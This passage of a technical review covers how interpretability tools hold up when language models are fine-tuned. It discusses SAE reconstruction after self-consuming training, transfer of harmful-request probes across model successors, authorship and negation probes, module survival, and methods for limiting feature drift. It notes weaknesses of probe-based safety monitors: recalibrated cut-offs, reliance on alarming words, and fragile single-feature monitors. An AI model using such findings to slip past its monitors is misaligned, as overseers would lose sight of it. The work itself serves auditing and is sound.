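Much larger changes occur when models train repeatedly on text they wrote themselves. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B each generate text and then train on it, for five rounds. A control copy of each model trained for equally long on fresh human text, to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of more training. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

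SAEs trained before the first round reconstructed the activations of each new generation less well, compared with the control. In Pythia, reconstruction worsened most with the widest dictionary. In Gemma, it stayed good at layer 5 but worsened moderately at layer 12 and a lot at layer 19.

Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified SAE that has no thresholds. Let $P$ project an activation onto the directions that the dictionary covers, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how strongly they vary in each direction. The reconstruction error is $\mathrm{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma]$. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

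$$S = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\big],$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ belongs to the best dictionary for the new activations. Suppose activations in a plane have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular one, and the dictionary covers a single direction. The best dictionary misses a variance of 1. If training turns the activations by an angle $\theta$, the old dictionary misses $1 + 3\sin^2\theta$, which is 1.75 for a turn of 30 degrees.

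Training the old SAE a little further on the new activations removed most of the extra error in both models. In Pythia, however, the individual features didn't recover. Simple classifiers that predicted properties of the text from only the one, two or five most useful features still did worse than in the control, although classifiers that used the whole code did about as well as in the control. The information was still in the code but had spread over more features.

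The simplified SAE shows how this can happen. Let $W$ be a matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and replace it with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The reconstruction stays the same, because $WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. But the code changes from $z$ to $Q^\top z$, which can spread the information in one feature across many. A classifier can undo this by rotating its own weights, but only if it uses the whole code rather than a single feature.

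In Gemma, no such loss remained once the SAE had adapted. Gupte and colleagues also trained each series of models only once, so the loss in Pythia could be specific to that run. Still, good reconstruction after an update evidently doesn't guarantee that single features are as informative as before.

### Probes on four families of models

A probe for harmful requests is useful to an outside auditor only if it keeps working when the developer replaces the model. Tsatsos tested this in October 2026 with four base models. Each had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1.

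The probe's training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, and the unsafe ones use the same words with harmful intent. For each prompt, the probe received the average activation over the last eight tokens at one layer. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on.

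The results are AUC scores, where AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The safety direction points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and the angles measure how far it turned between the base model and the successor.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: turn | Distilled: AUC | Instruction-tuned: turn | Instruction-tuned: AUC |
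|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35° | 0.875 | 34° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35° | 0.897 | 24° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31° | 0.903 | 17° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31° | 0.942 | 17° | 0.938 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC never fell by more than 0.011 and sometimes rose. On prompts from sources not used in training, AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The rotation was not specific to safety, since under distillation, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

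A probe can be out of date even if its AUC hasn't changed. On XSTest, a new probe trained on each successor beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033, so the old probe was slightly out of date. But safe and unsafe prompts had also become easier to tell apart in the successors, which made up for most or all of the loss.

### Why a fixed boundary tolerates a turn

A linear probe computes the score $w \cdot x + b$ for an activation $x$. A change to $x$ perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged, and in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to $w$.

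Even a turn that does affect $w$ costs little. Let $d'$ be the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread of the scores within each group. If both groups are round, bell-shaped clouds and $w$ points from one centre to the other, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the line between the centres turns by $\theta$ and the probe stays where it was, $d'$ shrinks to $d'\cos\theta$. For $d' = 2$, the AUC is 0.92. A turn of 17 degrees lowers it to 0.91, and a turn of 30 degrees lowers it to 0.89.

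On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles alone predict. Part of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output. The probes did not consistently beat the prediction on the instruction-tuned models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all shift up or down together. A monitor also needs a cut-off, and its performance was less stable than the AUC. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the base models' probes raised false alarms for 29% to 42% of prompts when used on the base models, and for 38% to 68% when used on the distilled models with the same cut-off. An auditor who reuses a probe should therefore set its cut-off again.

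### How much the probes rely on alarming words

A probe may transfer well only because it detects alarming vocabulary, which is the same in any model. Tsatsos tested this by training classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. On XSTest, the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.73 and the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, so the probes clearly detected more than vocabulary. On the other prompts, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, with the Llama-3.1-8B probe barely better than the text classifier.

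The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary requests and 59% to 81% of toxic ones. Harmless prompts that sounded dangerous fell in between, so the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Changing the test set also worsened their performance far more than changing the model did. With a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set.

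### Where the text is and where the answer forms

Tsatsos presented each prompt as plain text, without a question after it, so the probes were applied to activations from the request itself. A model's answer forms later, at the last position of the whole prompt. *Represented but misread*, published in November 2026, treats these separately, as representation (what a model's internal states contain about a text) and readout (how the model turns this into an answer).

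*Represented but misread* tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell human-written from AI-written German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes separated the two kinds well, with a median sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for articles and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and some were worse. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning it tended to judge human articles as more AI-like than AI articles. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the models' answers in all six families, by 0.34 on average.

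Probes transferred well between the base and final versions at the positions of the text, where $d'$ fell by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, the drop grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers, depending on the type of text. In four of the six final models, even a newly trained probe recovered less information about some of the texts at that position than in the base version.

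The good result at the text positions is less secure than it looks, because most of the probes for the summaries and articles scored at or near the maximum and could have lost some margin without scoring lower. The chats are a better test because their probes' scores had room to fall. The largest drop in $d'$ on the chats in any model was 0.16, from original values of 1.3 to 2.5.

These probes don't reveal any special self-knowledge either, since classifiers that counted words did as well or better. In the models the study tested, a probe trained on the newspaper articles sorted the chats the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. As with harmful requests, applying a probe to a new kind of text was riskier than applying it to a new version of the model.

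### Negated statements

Post-training can also improve a model's readout of what it represents. *Represented but misread* tested the same models on true and false statements containing a negation, for example that an Indian city is not in China. At the last position, probes separated true from false perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect this separation. The table gives the $d'$ of the models' answers, which has a maximum of 4.54.

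| Model | Answers of the base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models rarely answered "true" or "false", so their scores are less reliable. Still, post-training greatly improved the answers wherever the base model had used the information badly.

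In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements without a negation sorted the negated statements the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", which may explain what had gone wrong. After SFT, probes trained in the same way on the new checkpoints scored +0.69 and +3.05.

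At least part of the improvement in OLMo 2 came from a change in how the model represented the statement. When the researcher copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, this produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could already use the changed representation. In Apertus, the same exchange produced at most 23% of the improvement at any layer, while copying the activations at the positions after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. A probe whose accuracy stays near-perfect after fine-tuning can't detect such differences.

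### Changing the readout with 2,000 examples

The training data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. A search of the SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of questions about whether a statement is true, but none about whether a text came from a person or an AI.

To test this, *Represented but misread* fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. With these judgments, $d'$ rose from −0.30 to 4.28 on new news texts and from −0.06 to 2.18 on the separate newspaper articles, but fell from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. Randomly labelled judgments did not produce these gains.

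The probes showed that the change was mainly at the last position. At the text positions, they transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last position, the loss for newspaper articles was 2.09 in the upper layers with correct labels and 0.22 without any added judgments.

The fine-tuned model apparently failed on the chats because it had learned to read out something that the base model already represented, and kept using it where it was misleading. A probe for AI-written news, trained on the base model, gives the chats scores that run in the wrong direction. The fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with these scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce this failure, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary post-training damages the judgment of authorship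 in the same way.

### Why probes can last while codes change

Probes can stay stable while codes change because the two tests measure different things. A probe projects the activation vector onto one direction, and it passes the test if the projections keep prompts in roughly the same order. The cosine between two codes depends on whether each of thousands of features is active. In Gemma 3 1B, a 16-degree rotation accompanied a code cosine of 0.557. If the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by the same 16 degrees, the AUC of a probe with $d' = 2$ would drop only from 0.92 to 0.91.

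When one feature replaces another that points in nearly the same direction, the probe's score barely changes, because both features contribute almost the same amount to it. In the code cosine, however, the replacement counts as a complete loss.

The results also agree better when the tests are more alike. Reconstruction and probe scores both depend on the whole activation vector. Base dictionaries reconstructed activations well in Mistral-7B and in every tested layer of Dream-7B except the deepest. Depth matters for both dictionaries and probes. The codes in Gemma 3 1B changed most at layer 22, and the authorship probes' scores fell most in the upper layers at the position where the answer forms.

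None of these studies applied both a frozen dictionary and a frozen probe to the same pair of models. The closest evidence comes from the work on models trained on their own text. In Pythia, classifiers that used all of the dictionary's features performed about as well as the control, while those limited to a few features did worse, even though the researchers trained new classifiers for every generation. A monitor that relies on a single SAE feature is therefore probably more likely to fail after fine-tuning than a probe on the whole activation vector.

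## Whether modules survive fine-tuning, and how training can keep them

Few researchers have compared a model's modules, rather than its circuits or features, before and after fine-tuning. The predictions below are therefore inferences from theories of how modules form, and those theories weren't written with fine-tuning in mind.

### What the theories predict

If changing goals keep modules in place, training on one narrow goal should let them decay, as modules did in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. In the solvable version of that model, the penalty on large weights causes the decay, so we can estimate how fast it would be in a language model. At each step, AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. With plausible fine-tuning values of 0.00001 and 0.1, that fraction is one in a million. A thousand steps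 would remove 0.1% of any structure that the new task doesn't maintain, and removing half would take almost 700,000 steps. With LoRA, the original weights wouldn't decay, because the penalty applies only to the added weights.

Learning something new can do damage much faster. Take the two-by-two matrix from the solvable model in its modular form, where each input goes straight to its own output, and train it to turn (1, 1) into (2, 1). The first row starts at $a_{11} = 1$, $a_{12} = 0$, and its entries now have to add up to 2. Since both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both entries equally and stops at

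$$a_{11} = 1.5, \qquad a_{12} = 0.5.$$

The first output now depends unnecessarily on the second input. If the training data also includes (1, −1), with (2, −1) as the right answer, the only solution is $a_{11} = 2$, $a_{12} = 0$, and the modules survive. So narrow fine-tuning may threaten modules more because the new data never shows which inputs are irrelevant than because the old goals are missing.

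If a connection cost produced the modules, they should instead blur slowly once fine-tuning drops the cost. Training then no longer removes links between modules, but it rewards new ones only where they help with the new task. Soligo and colleagues' agents kept their modules because the deleted connections couldn't grow back. This prediction applies only to models trained with a connection cost, and ordinary language models are trained without one.

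If the layout is set early and later training only adjusts it, modules should survive a short fine-tuning run. In the circuit studies, the most important heads usually kept their roles when the base model could already do the task, which fits this prediction. But the result fits slow decay equally well, because a run of a few hundred steps is too short to show whether the layout is fixed or would take half a million steps to fade.

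### Experts and neurons before and after

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, made one of the few direct comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning. They gave 1,200 instructions of six kinds, such as programming and summarising, to four base models and their fine-tuned versions. For each instruction, they recorded which neurons were active on the largest share of tokens. For Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that picks four of 60 experts for each token, they also recorded how often it used each expert.

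| Model | Overlap of the most active neurons (Jaccard) | Correlation of expert use |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.56–0.62 | |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.51–0.59 | |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38–0.43 | |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44–0.59 | 0.91–0.94 |

Across the six kinds of instruction, the Qwen model used nearly the same experts for a given instruction before and after fine-tuning, but the set of most active neurons changed a lot. Zhang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly changes neurons inside the experts and does not change how work is divided among them.

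That may be right, but a correlation and a Jaccard overlap aren't on the same scale. Suppose the neurons' activity before and after fine-tuning follows a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.92, and we keep the most active 5% each time. The two sets would then share about two-thirds of their neurons, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The Qwen model's neurons could therefore be about as stable as its experts. The correlation also measures only how often the router chooses each expert, and fine-tuning can change what an expert computes without changing how often it is chosen.

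Another comparison, in *Flash Interpretability* (2025), uses the neurons' weights and the model's output layer to find the token that each MLP neuron is most closely tied to. That token was the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for 75.4% of neurons, including one for "dog". When the researchers fixed that neuron's output at a high value in the tuned model, the model always named the dog as its favourite animal, so the neuron still had its old effect. These results don't show whether neurons that used to work together still do.

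In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari and colleagues pruned Llama models to see which components mattered for which datasets. They linked the datasets to cognitive skills and grouped components that served similar skills into communities. Then they fine-tuned either the community relevant to a set of skills, a same-sized random set of components, or the whole model.

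Training only the relevant community changed the weights most, but it was not clearly more accurate than training random components. Training everything worked best. Like the base model's circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*, these communities are apparently a poor guide to which parts of a model to train. The experiment doesn't show whether they would survive training the whole model.

Finding modules in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that they survived tuning either. The six large models in which Han and colleagues found modules were all instruction-tuned. Tuning could have left the modules unchanged, or it could have sharpened, blurred or moved them. To find out, one would have to run the same tests on the base versions and check whether the same neurons belong to each module.

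Even counting the neurons that two functions share could miss a surviving module. Saha and colleagues also looked for separate parts for grammar and meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. As in their small networks, the separation was clearest after a linear change of coordinates and weakest between sets of single neurons. If fine-tuning rotated such a module, the count would indicate a loss even though the two functions were as separate as before.

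### Modules and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Modules should help, because learning in one module needn't disturb another. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tested this in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* by adding learning to the simulations in which a connection cost had produced modules.

Their simulated animals live for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season has four different foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and an animal has to learn which are which. Evolution sets the wiring of each animal's network, and the connections then change during the animal's life. Special units can turn this learning up or down in particular connections, as some chemical signals do in brains. In half of the 200 runs, selection also favoured networks with fewer connections.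 An animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Median score | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Learned weights reset after every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No units that control learning | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the second row, resetting the weights made every animal forget, and it removed the advantage of the connection cost. So the cost had helped mainly by reducing forgetting. Networks that evolved without the cost did better when they were forced to forget, probably because what they had learned in one season interfered with learning in the next.

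It's less clear that modules were responsible. The connection cost raised the median Q only from 0.20 to 0.25, while it cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5. Ellefsen and colleagues say they can't rule out that sparsity itself reduced forgetting. The modules also weren't quite the expected ones. In 31% of runs with the cost and 4% without it, the best division of the network put the reward and punishment signals in a different module from the foods. A later paper, *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, notes that separate modules for the two tasks did not emerge.

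The result also depends on being able to switch off learning in parts of the network. Without the units that control learning, the networks learned too little for their forgetting to be studied. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such mechanism, so gradient descent adjusts every trainable weight that affects the error, including those that an old skill depends on.

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with and without separate modules, all trained by gradient descent. In task A, the networks learned where six plants belong on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. In task B, they learned six new plants, with the same angle, a slightly different one or a very different one. They then returned to task A. One type of network had 50 recurrent units. The other had two separate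 modules of 25, one for each task's plants, and a shared output layer.

The modular networks forgot little under any conditions, and the way they were built nearly guarantees this. During task B, module A receives only zeros, so its activity is also zero in the equations Korte and colleagues give. Gradient descent therefore changes neither module A's weights nor the output weights connected to it.

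When its initial weights were large, the single network's activity spread over many dimensions, and it did about as well as the modular network. When they were small, its activity was confined to a few dimensions that the tasks had to share, and it forgot task A badly if the angles were very different. A language model has thousands of dimensions, which might leave enough room for new tasks, but experiments on networks of 50 units can't show whether they do. Changing the size of the initial weights also changes how a network learns, so the number of dimensions may not be the whole cause.

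Korte and colleagues built their modules by hand, without a connection cost. To match the evolved networks fully, a network would first have to develop its modules during training, and a connection cost alone may not be enough to produce them. Béna and Goodman point out that two earlier attempts with gradient descent needed an additional penalty or optimisation method before modules appeared.

### Training for separate clusters

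One way to keep modules through fine-tuning is to make them as separate as possible beforehand. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied spectral clustering to pretrained models and found highly entangled clusters. They then added a "clusterability loss" to the training objective to encourage clusters that don't interact. The resulting networks were more modular, with smaller circuits that overlapped less.

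Fine-tuning such a network without the extra loss raises the same problem as dropping a connection cost, because links between clusters can grow back wherever they help with the new task. A developer could keep the loss on during fine-tuning, or delete the weak links and hold them at zero, as Soligo and colleagues did. Either would limit what the model can learn, because few links would be available for a new task that requires two clusters to interact.

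### Experts trained separately and then merged

Developers can also train the modules separately. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) used a method called BAR to extend a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model, improving its mathematics, programming, tool use and safety.

1. For each field, make a model with two experts in every layer. One is a frozen copy of the chat model's MLP. The other starts from the MLP of the model before it was tuned for chat.
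2. Train the new expert on its own field. Mathematics and programming go through continued training on a large body of text, then SFT, then RL. Tool use and safety get only SFT.
3. Put the four new experts and the frozen copy into one model, and average the other layers over the four separately trained models.
4. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5% of the SFT data.

Everything outside the experts, including the attention heads, is shared. Earlier methods of this kind froze the shared layers, and Morrison and colleagues do so during continued training, but freezing them didn't work for the later stages. Tool use relies on special tokens that the chat model had never learned, and with the input and output layers frozen, training raised the tool-use score only from 19.6 to 20.3. Unfreezing those layers raised it to 46.4. In RL for mathematics, the reward stayed flat until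 the attention layers could change as well. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which MLPs can store, while later training changes behaviour, so it must also change what the model attends to.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model at the start | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
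| Further SFT and RL on all the new data | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Separate experts, merged | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retraining, SFT and RL only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retraining, all stages | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning, which changed little. Only retraining through all the stages did better, and it has to process every field again whenever one changes. With separate experts, the researchers could replace the programming expert with a better one and retrain only the router. This raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9, while mathematics, tool use and safety each changed by less than half a point.

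Separate training didn't protect everything. The chat score fell by ten points, as it did with ordinary further training. The experts also needed general chat data mixed into their supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics model scored 36.8 overall with that data and 25.8 without it, which was below the chat model's 31.3.

The merged model is large, and it needs most of its experts at once. With four of the five active for each token, it scored 55.1 in mathematics. With three, it scored 19.5, below the chat model it started from. If the modules were functionally separate, a mathematics problem should need little more than the mathematics expert and the frozen copy. So although BAR trains its experts separately, they don't function separately in the merged model. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in EMO. When they fine-tuned a quarter of its experts and put them back,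 the full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the fine-tuned quarter alone.

The averaging in step 3 can work because the shared layers stay fairly similar. If only the mathematics run changes an attention weight, the merged model gets a quarter of that change. Mathematics still scored 56.2 after merging, compared with 55.8 before. But averaging whole models that had gone through continued training gave an overall score of 6.5.

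BAR leaves the original chat model's MLPs unchanged, but RL changes the attention layers around them, and the new experts add their own output to the residual stream. The old MLPs therefore receive different inputs, so anyone who has studied a circuit that runs through them has to check it again.

### Penalties on feature drift

Drift penalties keep a single model and restrict how far training can move it. The classic version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds

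$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the loss, where $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value after the old task and $F_i$ estimates how much that task depends on it. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, found that EWC forces a poor choice on a language model. With a strong penalty, Gemma 2 9B retained 99% of what it learned over a series of tasks, but its average score on each task just after training was only 0.41. With a weaker penalty that score rose to 0.58, and the model retained 90%.

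They blame the decision to protect weights, because one weight serves many unrelated features. They calculated that protecting the most important neurons for one task would constrain other tasks' features 91–96% as much as the protected task's own features. Protecting features directly reduced this to 43–61%.

Their method therefore uses a frozen SAE. For each feature $i$, the drift $d_i$ is the average absolute change in its strength since before fine-tuning. A score $m_i$ between 0 and 1 says how strongly the new task uses that feature or others with similar directions. The training loss is

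$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} (1-m_i)\,\max(0,\ d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max(0,\ \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2,$$

where $F$ is now the number of features. The middle term lets features that the task doesn't use drift freely up to $\varepsilon_s$ and penalises them beyond that. If $\varepsilon_s$ is 0.1, a drift of 0.08 costs nothing and a drift of 0.3 contributes 0.04 before weighting. The last term penalises features that the task does use if they change too little, so that the model can't avoid the penalty by learning nothing.

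This version needs no data from old tasks. A second version stores the model's internal states for 200 examples of each old task and penalises changes to any feature on those examples.

Ning and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on eight tasks in a row, from judging financial news to completing code. They compared their method with EWC and O-LoRA. O-LoRA gives each task its own low-rank adapter and keeps that adapter's directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks.

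| Method | Average score at the end | Share of each score retained | Seconds per step | Stored per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 69% | 1.70 | nothing |
| EWC | 0.524 | 90% | 1.80 | 6.5 GB |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 0.539 | 93% | 1.88 | 197 KB |
| Feature penalty, stored examples | 0.559 | 97% | 2.26 | 1.4 GB |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 97% | 1.78 | 0.45 GB |

The version without old data beat EWC by only 0.015, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs, so its clearest advantage here is storage. Keeping the tasks in separate adapters gave the best result, but that order didn't hold everywhere. On ten biomedical tasks, the version with stored examples scored 0.620 and O-LoRA 0.509, and on Llama 3.1 8B the two were level.

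The last term of the loss also helped retain old skills. Adding it to the middle term raised the share retained from 85% to 91% in a single run without stored examples. It may help by pushing the change towards features that the new task uses, so that other features change less.

A drift penalty protects individual features but doesn't necessarily protect modules. The loss has no term for which features work together or which connections link them, so two modules could merge while each feature stays within its limit. The penalty also misses changes that the dictionary doesn't represent. The public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B captured only about 57% of the variance in the model's activations on these tasks, so Ning and colleagues trained their own, which captured about 90%.
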